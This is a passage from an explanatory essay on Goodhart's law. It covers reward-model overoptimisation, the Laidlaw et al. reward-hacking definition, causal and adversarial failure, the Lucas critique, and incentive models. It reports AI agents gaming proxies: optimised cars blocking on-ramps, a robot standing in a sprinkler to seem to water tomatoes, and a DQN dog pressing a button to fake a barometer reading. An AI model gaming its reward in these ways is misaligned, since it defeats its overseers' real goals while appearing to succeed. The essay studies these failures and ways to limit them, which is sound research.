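|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Across the original model's answers, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88, even though C has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability. Someone who checked 20 answers would have a two-in-three chance of seeing no C, in which case they would find a perfect correlation.

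Gans compares the original model, whose average acceptability is 0.743, with the limit of extreme optimisation, where the model always answers C and acceptability is 0.4. The formula for training with a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(M/β), also gives the steps in between:

| Penalty strength β | Share of C | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
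| Original model | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

At first, training mostly replaces B with A, which raises both reward and acceptability. Once B has almost disappeared, training can raise reward further only by replacing A with C. Each replacement raises reward by 0.02 and lowers acceptability by 0.5. B's share cannot fall below zero, and this limit corresponds to the fence.

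Training changes how often the model gives each of the three answers, but not their quality. Machine-learning researchers call this change in frequency *distribution shift*. The correlation of 0.88 applied to a mixture in which C had little weight.

### Defining reward hacking by a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They start from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when two conditions hold:

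- Across the states and actions that the base policy produces, the proxy has a positive correlation *r* with the goal.
- A policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy did.

The correlation condition excludes reward functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as the goal multiplied by −1. The comparison with the base policy excludes disappointing results that are still no worse than the base policy. For example, the walker in the field lost two points after reaching the fence but still finished ahead of the start, so that case doesn't count. Gans's model counts once its acceptability falls below 0.743.

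Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five simulated tasks:

- In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits their political cost.
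- In a diabetes simulator, the policy gives insulin. The goal is the patient's health, but the proxy puts saving money on insulin first.
- In a chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the goal.
- In a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

In all five, the proxy correlated with the goal under the base policy, but optimising the proxy worsened results on the goal. The table gives median results on the goal from five training runs. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

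| Task | Base policy | Optimised for the proxy | Proxy with a penalty | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the breakdown in correlation to unfamiliar states and actions. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the correlation between speed and commuting time in ordinary traffic did not cover that case. But unfamiliar behaviour is not always the cause, and their definition applies whatever breaks the correlation.

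### Staying close to familiar behaviour

If unfamiliar cases are the problem, a controller can optimise less hard. Demski and Garrabrant discuss one such method, *quantilisation*, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed. The controller starts with a distribution of options whose average error is assumed to be at most *c*, then picks at random from the top fraction *f*, ranked by the proxy. The expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*, because in the worst case all the error is in that fraction.

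In Gans's example, picking at random from the top half of the original model's answers gives an average acceptability of 0.88, better than any level of training in the table. Picking from the top tenth gives 0.80, and picking from the top fiftieth gives only C, which has an acceptability of 0.40. Demski and Garrabrant worry about this pattern, in which a stricter cut-off seems to improve performance while the risk builds up, possibly until a sudden failure. The method also doesn't specify where the controller can find a trusted distribution.

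The penalty in the table of results comes from a theorem that Laidlaw and colleagues prove. It measures the gains in goal and proxy over the base policy in standard deviations:

gain in goal ≥ (1/*r*) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)).

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, which is calculated by dividing the new policy's frequency for each state and action by the base policy's, averaging this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracting one. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the goal and a remainder, whose variance under the base policy is 1 − *r*². Moving to the new policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most the square-root term, so any further gain in the proxy must come from the part that follows the goal.

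For Gans's model at β = 0.1, the theorem guarantees an acceptability of at least 0.80, and the actual value is 0.82. For a model that always answers C, it guarantees only 0.37, so it does not rule out the actual fall to 0.40. The theorem also does not apply to policies that do things the base policy never does.

Chi-squared divergence increases far more than KL divergence when rare outputs become common. In the earlier example where KL was only 0.08 nats, χ² is about 100.

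The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the probabilities of actions, whereas the theorem concerns how often the policy reaches each situation. In the diabetes task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stays close to it in its actions, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in actions produced no improvement on the base policy in this task, while penalising changes in how often the policy reaches each situation produced the score of −47,600. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two penalties are equivalent.

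The results with a penalty are somewhat better than a designer could expect, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that worked best on the goal, and a designer could not normally observe the goal. A penalty for leaving the base policy also discourages good policies that are far from it. The penalised policies achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement that came from training on the goal itself in the traffic and diabetes tasks, but about a ninth in the pandemic task.

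## Why can acting on a measure break its link to the goal?

Causal failure can occur even at ordinary values of a proxy, when the controller raises the proxy directly instead of choosing cases where it is already high.

### Observing a high score and setting one

Suppose the invented school wants its pupils to know more history but has no history exam. It uses a reading test instead, because pupils learn most of their history from books. In a causal diagram, one arrow runs from reading skill to history knowledge, another from reading skill to a pupil's test answers, and a third from those answers to the score. No arrow connects the score and history knowledge directly.

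In this example, every quantity is normally distributed and measured in points above or below the original average. Reading skill has a standard deviation of 10. History knowledge is reading skill plus other influences with a standard deviation of 5. The answers reflect reading skill exactly, and the score adds a marking error with a standard deviation of 5. Score and history knowledge then have a correlation of 0.8, and pupils who score 20 points above average are, on average, 16 points above average in history knowledge.

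Now the head teacher picks a pupil at random and writes a score of 20 in the mark book. The pupil's expected history knowledge is still zero, because a score of 20 was evidence of knowledge only when reading skill helped produce it.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for setting a variable, to distinguish this from observing it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, setting a variable replaces the equation that normally determines it with a fixed value and leaves every other equation alone. In the diagram, this deletes the arrows into that variable. When M and G are linked only by a common cause,

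P(G | M = *m*) ≠ P(G), but P(G | do(M = *m*)) = P(G).

Economists recognised the problem long before Goodhart. In a 1941 funding request, Jakob Marschak distinguished "meteorological" inference, which predicts events that nobody controls, from "engineering" inference, which estimates the effects of a policy. He warned that the two often need very different regression coefficients (Bjerkholt, 2010, *The "Meteorological" and the "Engineering" Type of Econometric Inference*). In the school example, the meteorological coefficient is 0.8 points of history per point of score. The engineering coefficient is 1 if the school raises scores by teaching reading, and 0 if it alters the marks.

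Garrabrant's original list, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, notes that causal failure disappears if the controller only selects. For example, a history club that admits the top scorers in reading will get members who know more history than average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, however, uses the term "causal Goodhart" for a case of selection. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection may then favour longer answers that are no better. But the longer answers in an ordinary sample would still be more informative on average, so choosing them would help somewhat. Length would become useless as a measure only if an intervention made answers longer without making them more informative.

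### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish interventions on a shared cause of the goal and the measure (reading skill, in the school example), on an intermediate link (the answers), and on the measure itself (the score). The table also includes two milder interventions, which add the same amount for every pupil instead of bringing everyone to the same level.

| What the school does | Average score | Average history knowledge | Correlation |
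|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Brings every pupil's reading skill to 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Raises every pupil's reading skill by 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Gives every pupil answers worth 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes a score of 20 for every pupil | 20 | 0 | Undefined, because scores no longer vary |
| Adds 20 to every pupil's score | 20 | 0 | 0.8 |

Bringing every pupil's reading skill to 20 is an intervention on the shared cause. History knowledge improves as much as the score, but the correlation disappears because the two varied together only through differences in reading skill. The remaining differences in score are marking errors, so a history prize for the top scorer would reward luck. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skill, which weakens the correlation between pupils' results on two different tests. They point out that the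 outcome need not be worse than before, but that further selection or intervention based on the measure can be counterproductive. For instance, once every pupil reads as well as possible, the school can raise scores further only in ways that don't improve history knowledge.

Handing out the answers intervenes on an intermediate link. Manheim and Garrabrant draw this case as a chain that starts from the goal, as in a real history exam, where knowledge determines the answers and the answers determine the score. In both tests, the score rises while the goal stays the same, and the two become independent.

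The head teacher who alters the mark book changes the measure directly, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *metric manipulation*. Changing only some of the scores leaves the measure partly useful. If the head teacher adds 20 points to the scores of a randomly chosen half of the pupils, the measure's correlation with the goal falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

As in the earlier school examples, the correlation doesn't show which interventions helped. Whether an intervention helped depends on whether a path of arrows leads from the variable the school changed to history knowledge. There is such a path from reading skill, but not from the answers or the score.

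### A perfect correlation is not enough

Causal failure doesn't require a noisy measure like the school's. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (Sargsyan, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this for a very simple case. A hidden cause equals 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the measure M and the goal G always equal it. Someone who observes that M is 1 can be certain that G is 1, but if they set M to 1, G is 1 only with probability *p*, the same as if they had set M to 0 or done nothing.

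Nothing in this example is extreme, because 1 is an everyday value of M, and the model contains no opponent. The controller can also know the relationship between M and G perfectly. That knowledge is not enough, because three different diagrams produce exactly the same observations:

| Diagram | Probability that G = 1 after observing M = 1 | Probability that G = 1 after setting M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
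| M causes G | 1 | 1 |
| G causes M | 1 | *p* |
| A hidden cause produces both | 1 | *p* |

The data will fit all three diagrams equally well, however long the controller watches M and G. The conference talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* makes a similar point about the measures that developers use to train and evaluate AI systems. A correlation between a measure and the target does not show that improving the measure will keep improving the target.

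### Ashton's barometer experiment

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant concedes that people often avoid simple versions of this error, such as taking up basketball to become taller after noticing that tall people are better at it. Garrabrant could not think of a good example involving AI, but Ashton (2020) built one in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* from a standard philosophical example in which air pressure affects both a barometer and the weather.

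A simulated dog has to decide when to go for a walk and whether to wear a coat. In the first experiment, air pressure is equally likely to be high or low in each period. High pressure brings sun in the next period 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. The barometer shows the current pressure correctly 90% of the time. The dog can wait, go out with a coat, go out without one, or press a button that makes the barometer read high in the next period. A walk without a coat earns 8 points in sun and loses 8 in rain. A walk with a coat earns 4 points in rain and loses 8 in sun. Each period indoors loses the dog 1 point.

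A genuine high reading means an 82% chance of sun, so going out without a coat is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 ≈ 5.1 points on average. If the reading is high because the dog pressed the button, the chance of sun is only 50% and the same walk is worth nothing. Ignoring a small discount on later rewards, the dog's main options after a low reading are worth:

- 3.1 points for waiting until the barometer reads high
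- 1.8 points for going out with a coat
- −1 point for pressing the button and then going out without a coat

Ashton trained two standard algorithms on this task, ten times each. DQN (deep Q-network) uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action in each situation. A2C (advantage actor-critic) also uses neural networks but improves its current strategy. When the dog could not see the pressure, DQN learned to press the button after a low reading in all ten runs and earned 2.05 points on average. A2C learned to wait in all ten runs and earned 4.15. When the dog could see the pressure, neither algorithm pressed the button, and DQN earned 5.39.

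In a second experiment, pressure stayed the same from one period to the next 75% of the time, so the current weather was also a clue. With the pressure hidden, DQN again learned to press the button in all ten runs, and its average reward was 0.87. A2C did not learn to press it in any run, and its average reward was 3.58.

Ashton suggests two reasons for the difference. First, DQN learns from random batches of stored experience, but the stored situations don't include whether the dog had just pressed the button. The batches therefore mix genuine high readings, worth 5.1 points, with artificial ones, worth nothing. DQN estimates the value of a high reading as somewhere in between, and pressing the button looks like a sure way to get one. Second, DQN is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one strategy from data produced by another, so successful walks after genuine readings raise its estimate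 of the value of pressing the button. A2C is *on-policy*, meaning it learns only from data produced by its current strategy. If that strategy relies on the button, wet walks soon follow high readings, and the estimated value of those readings falls.

The experiments did not test this explanation separately, so it remains a hypothesis. Ashton also acknowledges that the setup was unfavourable to the algorithms, since a record of past actions might have solved the problem and methods for hidden variables already existed, but argues that real applications almost always have hidden variables, some with effects that outlast any practical record. The A2C result could also be peculiar to this environment. Even so, DQN's trouble was telling the readings it had observed from those it had set, rather than a lack of experiments, since it had pressed the button many times and experienced the results.

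### Is this only a mistake about causes?

In *Goodhart typology via structure, function, and randomness*, Mateusz argues that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding causal relationships. A controller who knew how each possible intervention would affect the goal, and had time to calculate the results, would choose the best one. DQN fits this account, since a learner that had correctly modelled the button as having no effect on air pressure would not press it. If this account is right, causal failure is just the familiar error of confusing correlation with causation and doesn't need a separate law.

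Manheim and Garrabrant, by contrast, write that causal failure can occur without uncertainty or a misunderstanding of the relationships. The disagreement is partly about definitions. For Mateusz, a failure always involves a mistake, because the result must disappoint the controller, who then sees that a different intervention would have been better. Manheim and Garrabrant count any collapse of the relationship between goal and proxy as a failure. Understanding the causes protects the goal but does not preserve its correlation with the proxy. For example, a school that brings every pupil's reading skill to 20 could predict all the results in advance, but its reading test would still stop showing who knows the most history.

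An intervention can also change the causal structure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be accurate when the regulator consults it, but building many windmills will slow the wind. Mateusz calls this a *non-interference failure* because the regulator learned the right causal structure, but the intervention then changed it. Mateusz adds that this is strictly impossible, since changing a variable cannot change a complete causal diagram. The regulator's diagram must have been missing an arrow from windmills to wind speed.

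That is true, but it would not have helped a regulator who relied on past data. The number of windmills was zero in every observation, so no record of wind speeds could have revealed the missing arrow, and the regulator would have needed to know some physics to find it.

Real policies also rarely do what Pearl's definition requires, which is to change one variable and leave everything else alone. Suppose the school correctly finds that each extra point of reading skill adds a point of history knowledge, because pupils spend their free afternoons reading history books. It then fills those afternoons with reading lessons. Reading improves, but history does not, because the lessons have taken the time pupils used to spend on history books. People who learn what a controller rewards can also change how the variables are related by changing their behaviour.

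Trying the new timetable with one class first would have exposed the problem. A trial with one windmill would have been less useful, because windmills slow the wind noticeably only when there are many of them.

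## What happens when people learn the rule and respond to it?

Goodhart's own example was the British money supply in the early 1970s, when a relation that had looked stable failed soon after the Bank of England began to rely on it. Goodhart (1984) describes the experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the 1975 Sydney paper. Banks and companies had changed their behaviour, but whether they did so in response to the Bank's use of the figures is disputed.

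### The British money figures

People hold money because it is convenient, but they could earn more interest on other assets. In *The importance of money* (1970), Goodhart and Crockett explained that people adjust their holdings until the extra convenience just offsets the interest they give up. A country's residents should therefore hold more money when their incomes rise and less when other assets pay higher interest. By the end of the 1960s, economists seemed to have found a stable relation of this kind in British data, according to a later Bank of England article, *A transactions demand for money*. If the relation was stable, the Bank could work out how far to raise interest rates to slow the growth of money.

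In 1974 the Bank published Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, which tested the relation. Hacche fitted equations to quarterly data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971. The equations predicted the quantity of money from spending or income, prices and interest rates, and allowed people time to adjust. Hacche compared their predictions with the actual figures for the next ten quarters. Each prediction started from the true quantity of money in the previous quarter, so errors could not build up. If an equation still held, its error would exceed two standard errors in only about one quarter in twenty.

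The equation for M1, a narrow measure of money that excludes time deposits, missed by that much in two quarters out of ten, while the equation for M3, a broad measure that includes them, did so in eight. Each time, M3 had grown faster than predicted. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, says M0 was the measure that failed, but Hacche's figures point to M3.

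### Deregulation as a rival explanation

In September 1971 the Bank had introduced reforms called Competition and Credit Control, which ended the limits on bank lending. The main high-street banks also gave up their agreement to pay depositors two percentage points less than the Bank's official rate. They began to compete for large deposits, partly by issuing certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money left with a bank. Before the reforms, a rise in market interest rates gave companies a reason to move money out of the banks. Afterwards, a rise in market rates also raised the interest on large deposits, so companies had less reason to move their money.

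At times companies could even profit by borrowing money and depositing it, because bank lending rates adjusted more slowly than market rates. A company that borrowed £1 million at 10% and put it in certificates of deposit paying 11% would make £10,000 a year. The new deposit would add to M3, even though the company had no plans to spend more.

Hacche thought the reforms were the main reason for the failed predictions. The errors were largest for M3 as a whole and for companies' share of it, where large deposits mattered most, while the equation for households' holdings worked well until early 1973. Certificates of deposit held outside the banks grew from about £420 million to £1,470 million in five quarters. Canada's money figures had behaved similarly after a comparable reform in 1967.

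Hacche also added the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the M3 equation and re-estimated it with data up to the end of 1972. The certificate rate had a statistically significant effect, but the other coefficients changed as well. For example, the long-run response of M3 to a 1% rise in real spending rose from about 0.5% to about 1%. Hacche concluded that the certificate rate could not account for all the errors.

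Later studies give stronger support to deregulation as the explanation. Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, estimated an equation for 1964 to 1985 that included the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts, and found no sign that the 1971 reforms disrupted it. Ericsson, Hendry and Prestwich (1997), in *The Demand for Broad Money in the United Kingdom, 1878-1993*, found that one equation fitted the whole period with constant coefficients once they measured deregulation and the interest that people gave up by holding money. Both studies had the benefit of hindsight. Officials in 1971 could not have included the interest rate on high-interest chequing accounts because no bank offered them yet.

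Regulation may also have helped to create the old relation. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, points out that when banks ration credit, the published interest rate understates how hard it is to borrow. The quantity of money may have tracked this difficulty, which also affected spending. If so, money would have been a useful sign of future spending only while the rationing lasted.

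The effect of deregulation is hard to separate from the effect of using money as a guide in British data, because the Bank began to pay more attention to the money figures when it deregulated the banks. The Bank also put only limited pressure on the figures. Hacche describes them as indicators that helped to shape policy, and *The long road to 1981*, a history of British money targets, notes that raising interest rates became politically unacceptable.

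Goodhart's best evidence comes from comparing several countries. According to *Goodhart's law*, each country tended to choose the measure of money that had the most stable past relation to national income, and by 1975 that relation seemed to have broken down most for the chosen measures. But the paper gives no figures, and regressional failure alone would produce some of this pattern, since the measure with the best record had probably been lucky. For Britain, deregulation is the better-supported explanation. Banks and companies were still responding to a change of policy, but probably mainly to the end of the old restrictions.

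### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why a change of policy can alter relations like these. The argument of Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, has five steps:

1. Economic models predict quantities such as consumption and investment from current conditions and policy, with coefficients estimated from past data.
2. The coefficients reflect people's decisions, such as how much of their income households spend.
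3. Those decisions depend partly on what people expect to happen.
4. What people expect depends on the policy that they believe is in force.
5. A change of policy that people understand therefore changes their decisions, and with them the coefficients.

An economist who uses an old equation to predict the effects of a new policy assumes that people will go on expecting the old policy. Lucas accepted such equations for short-term forecasts and praised their record. But forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and rarely used data from before 1947, which suggested to Lucas that the coefficients were drifting. He claimed little originality for the argument and credited Marschak, among others, with anticipating it.

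One of Lucas's examples concerns inflation and output. Suppose a firm sees the price of its product rise by more than it expected. If demand for that product has grown, the firm should produce more. If all prices are rising, it should not. The firm cannot tell which has happened, so it has the same problem as someone reading a noisy score. With invented numbers, let price changes specific to the product have a standard deviation of 2 points, and surprises in general inflation a standard deviation of 1 point. The firm then attributes 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, of the unexpected rise to demand for its own product. If it raises output by 1% for each point that it attributes in this way, and the product-specific changes cancel out across the economy, then

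output above trend = 0.8 × (inflation − expected inflation).

If inflation has averaged 2% and firms expect 2%, an economist who studies the data will find

output above trend = 0.8 × inflation − 1.6.

According to this equation, the government could keep output 4% above trend by keeping inflation at 7%. The equation would be right in the first year, because firms would still expect 2% inflation. Once they expected 7%, output would return to trend and inflation would still be 7%.

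| Policy | Average inflation | Standard deviation of surprises | Relation in the data | Average output above trend | Prediction of the old equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2% | 1 point | 0.8 × inflation − 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher inflation | 7% | 1 point | 0.8 × inflation − 5.6 | 0 | 4% |
| Higher and more erratic inflation | 7% | 4 points | 0.2 × inflation − 1.4 | 0 | 4% |

The slope also changes under the erratic policy. Surprises in general inflation are now so large that firms attribute only 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, of an unexpected price rise to their own product.

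An old equation can also predict too small an effect. Lucas considers a tax credit for firms that buy machines, when capital costs 14% a year and machines lose 15% of their value each year. A 10% credit cuts the price of a £100 machine to £90. If the credit is permanent, a year-old machine also sells for 10% less, and the firm saves only £2.90 on a year's use. If the credit lasts for one year, the resale value stays the same and the firm saves £11.40.

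Now suppose the credit returns after five years on average. In a year without it, firms have a reason to wait, because a one-in-five chance of a credit next year lowers the expected resale value of a machine bought now by £1.70. Switching the credit on therefore makes a difference of £13.10, about 4.5 times the figure for a permanent credit. Lucas calculates that the stock of machines firms want would also rise by about 4.5 times as much as standard models predict, because those models treated every credit as permanent. The ratio would probably be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

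### How Lucas's claim differs from Goodhart's

Lucas's argument applies even without a proxy, a target or anyone trying to raise a score. The firms in the inflation example are trying to set their own output sensibly and have no interest in the government's figures. Lucas also does not claim that relations collapse. When inflation rises steadily to 7%, the slope stays at 0.8 and only the constant changes, which an economist who understood how firms decide could have predicted. Lucas therefore thought economists could assess the effects of fixed rules that people understand, but had little hope of doing so for one-off measures.

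Unlike the Lucas critique, Goodhart's law did not come from a theory of behaviour. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart writes that it contains the core of the critique but is "rather more general", because it also covers the authorities. Officials who have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or do nothing when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the result.

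Economists have disputed how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, separate two claims that readers often combine. One is that economists should build models that allow for how people respond to policy. The other is an explanation of why inflation and unemployment rose together in the United States in the 1970s. Economists whose models Lucas had criticised, including Lawrence Klein, Alan Blinder and Otto Eckstein, questioned the second claim. They tried to test whether policy changes had altered people's behaviour, and generally looked for other causes.

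They also objected to Lucas's remedy, which was to assume that people's expectations match the true probabilities. Klein wanted economists to study how people actually form expectations. The models economists later built to meet Lucas's critique have the same weakness if the quantities they hold fixed, such as how often firms change their prices, depend on policy.

Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, so an old equation may remain useful for some time after a small policy change. Ericsson and colleagues found constant coefficients, which suggests that some decision rules stay the same through large policy changes, provided economists measure the right variables.

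### Agents who want a higher score

In adversarial failure, unlike in Lucas's examples, the agents care about the controller's measure because they gain from it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who already have aims that the measure can serve from agents whose motive is a reward the controller offers.

Someone who plans to take out a loan and never repay it belongs to the first group. If the lender approves people with steady jobs and few debts, this person will try to look like one of them. The lender may not be able to predict this from past data, because earlier applicants did not know the rule and had no reason to imitate good borrowers. The lender also can't rely on asking applicants about their aims, since a dishonest applicant will hide them.

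The second group produces the cobra effect, named after the supposed bounty on cobras in colonial India. In the usual version, British officials in Delhi cancelled the bounty after finding out that people were breeding cobras to claim it. The breeders then released their now worthless snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert popularised the name in a 2001 book. The story usually comes without dates, names or figures, so it is better to treat it as a parable than as evidence. The Hanoi case supports only the part about breeding animals for a bounty.

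The cobra story, even as a parable, leaves out that a bounty can work up to a point. Suppose catching a wild cobra costs 2 rupees while the snakes are common, and more as they become scarce. Rearing one in captivity always costs 6 rupees.

- With a bounty of 5 rupees, people hunt until the next wild snake would cost more than 5 rupees to catch. Nobody breeds snakes, because each one would lose a rupee.
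- With a bounty of 8 rupees, breeders make 2 rupees on each snake. Anyone with limited time will now breed snakes in preference to hunting a wild one that costs more than 6 rupees to catch.

Officials who saw the first bounty succeed might raise it to get rid of the remaining snakes, and would then pay mostly for farmed ones. The bounty fails once it exceeds the cost of producing a dead cobra by a method that doesn't reduce the wild population, such as farming. Officials who knew that cost could have kept the bounty below it.

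### Predictions that allow for manipulation

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, study what a controller can do when it knows the cost to people of altering their data. In their model, the controller estimates a prediction rule from clean data, from people with no reason to manipulate it. The controller then applies the rule to new people, who know the rule and can alter their data at that cost.

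An example with one test shows how this works. Suppose a university has found that

predicted degree mark = 20 + 0.5 × entrance test score.

New applicants can pay for coaching that raises their test score without improving their degree mark. Each applicant values one extra predicted mark at 1 unit, and raising the score by *m* points costs *m*²/40 units. Another point of score raises the predicted mark by 0.5, which is worth 0.5 units, and adds *m*/20 units of cost. Applicants stop at *m* = 10, where the added benefit and cost are equal. The university then overestimates every applicant's degree mark by 5.

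If the slope is *b* and the cost of raising the score by *m* is *cm*²/2, each applicant raises it by *b*/*c* and the overestimate is *b*²/*c*. Halving the slope therefore cuts the overestimate to a quarter. When a rule uses several measures with the same cost of manipulation, the overestimate is proportional to the sum of the squared slopes.

| Rule | Points gained by coaching | Overestimate of degree mark | Cost to each applicant |
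|---|---|---|---|
| One test, slope 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| One test, slope 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Two tests, slope 0.25 each | 5 on each | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Statisticians use *ridge regression*, which penalises the sum of the squared slopes, usually to stop a model from fitting noise. Hennessy and Goodhart show that the same penalty makes sense as a response to manipulation when manipulation costs are quadratic, as they are here. If costs rise extremely steeply, everyone manipulates by nearly the same amount whatever the slope. The bias is then proportional to the sum of the slopes' absolute values, which is the penalty in another standard method, the *lasso*.

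Flatter slopes also make the rule less sensitive to real differences between applicants. In this example the university has a better option. Coaching adds 10 points to every score, so the university can keep the slope at 0.5 and lower the constant from 20 to 15. The predictions are then as accurate as they were before coaching, and the ranking of applicants doesn't change. But applicants still waste 2.5 units each on coaching, because the slope still rewards it. Hennessy and Goodhart find that averaging several models reduces this waste. The two-test rule in the table suggests why, since spreading the weight over two equally good tests halves what applicants spend on coaching.

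The correction is different if the cost of altering data depends on the percentage change, and Hennessy and Goodhart warn that the standard penalties are inappropriate in that case. Suppose every applicant finds it worthwhile to inflate their score by 40% times the slope, so by 20% when the slope is 0.5. Someone with a true score of 50 gains 10 points and someone with a true score of 100 gains 20. Changing the constant can't correct both scores, so the university has to lower the slope.

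It might divide 0.5 by 1.2, which gives 0.417. But applicants who face a slope of 0.417 will inflate their scores by only 16.7%, and the university will now underestimate them. The solution of Hennessy and Goodhart is to test each possible rule on the clean data as if people had already responded to that particular rule. Here this means finding a slope *b* for which

*b* × (1 + 0.4*b*) = 0.5,

and the answer is about 0.427. Applicants then inflate their scores by 17.1%, and the predictions are correct.

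Both corrections depend on knowing what manipulation costs and, in these examples, on everyone responding in the same way. Suppose only half the applicants can get coaching, which raises their scores by 10 points, and the university cannot tell who was coached. It can lower the constant by 2.5 to make its predictions right on average, but it will then overestimate each coached applicant and underestimate each of the others by 2.5 marks. Some coached applicants will also rank above uncoached applicants who would have earned higher marks.

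### A bar that allows for exaggeration

A decision can remain correct even when the reports behind it are inaccurate. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study an agent, such as a company or an AI system, that wants approval for an action and reports how likely it is to succeed. A controller pays the agent according to a *strictly proper scoring rule*, under which an honest report earns the most on average, but also uses the report to decide whether to approve the action. The agent therefore has a reason to exaggerate the chance of success.

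Suppose the controller gains 2 if an approved action succeeds, loses 3 if it fails, and gets nothing if it withholds approval. It should approve actions with a success probability above 0.6. Suppose also that an agent that believes the probability is *p* but reports *r* loses (*r* − *p*)² on average, as under one common scoring rule, and that approval is worth 0.04 to the agent in the same units. The agent will then exaggerate by up to 0.2 to get approval, because 0.2² = 0.04.

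If the controller approves every report of at least 0.6, agents who believe the probability is only 0.4 can get approval. If it requires a report of at least 0.8, only agents with beliefs of 0.6 or more will find it worthwhile to report that much. Those with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.8 all report 0.8, so the reports no longer reveal what these agents believe. But the controller approves exactly the actions it would have approved if it could read the agents' beliefs.

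Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar exists for every strictly proper scoring rule, as long as approval is not worth too much to the agent. They also prove that the conflict is unavoidable, because the approval rule that is best for the controller always makes honest reporting suboptimal for some agents. The probability of approval can rise gradually over a range of reports instead of jumping from zero to one at the bar, but if it rises too slowly the controller will make some wrong decisions.

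The controller needs to know how much agents value approval compared with accuracy, but not how common each belief is. If approval is really worth 0.09, agents will exaggerate by up to 0.3, so those with beliefs as low as 0.5 will clear a bar of 0.8. The controller should have set the bar at 0.9 to keep out agents with beliefs below 0.6. If approval is worth more than 0.16, some of these agents will gain by reporting complete certainty, and no bar can keep them out.

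## Why does effort leave what is not measured?

An incentive can damage something valuable by rewarding other work that takes the same time. This can happen even if nobody cheats and every reported figure is accurate. In the earlier school example, the extra reading lessons took up afternoons that pupils had spent on history books. Economists study the general case with *multitask* models, in which one person divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

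### Two tasks and one unit of effort

Suppose a history teacher divides effort between facts, which the exam covers, and essay writing, which it doesn't. Let *e*₁ be the effort spent on facts and *e*₂ the effort spent on essays. The goal is

G = √*e*₁ + √*e*₂.

Because of the square roots, the first hour on either task does more good than the tenth. A teacher with one unit of effort does the most good by splitting it evenly, for a total of 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41.

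Now suppose the school rewards the teacher according to

M = √*e*₁ + *w*√*e*₂,

where *w* is the weight on essays. To get the highest M, the teacher shifts effort until a little more of it would raise M equally on either task. This happens when 1/(2√*e*₁) = *w*/(2√*e*₂), or *e*₂ = *w*²*e*₁. If essays have half the weight of facts, they get a quarter as much effort.

| Weight on essays | Total effort | Effort on facts | Effort on essays | Goal |
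|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
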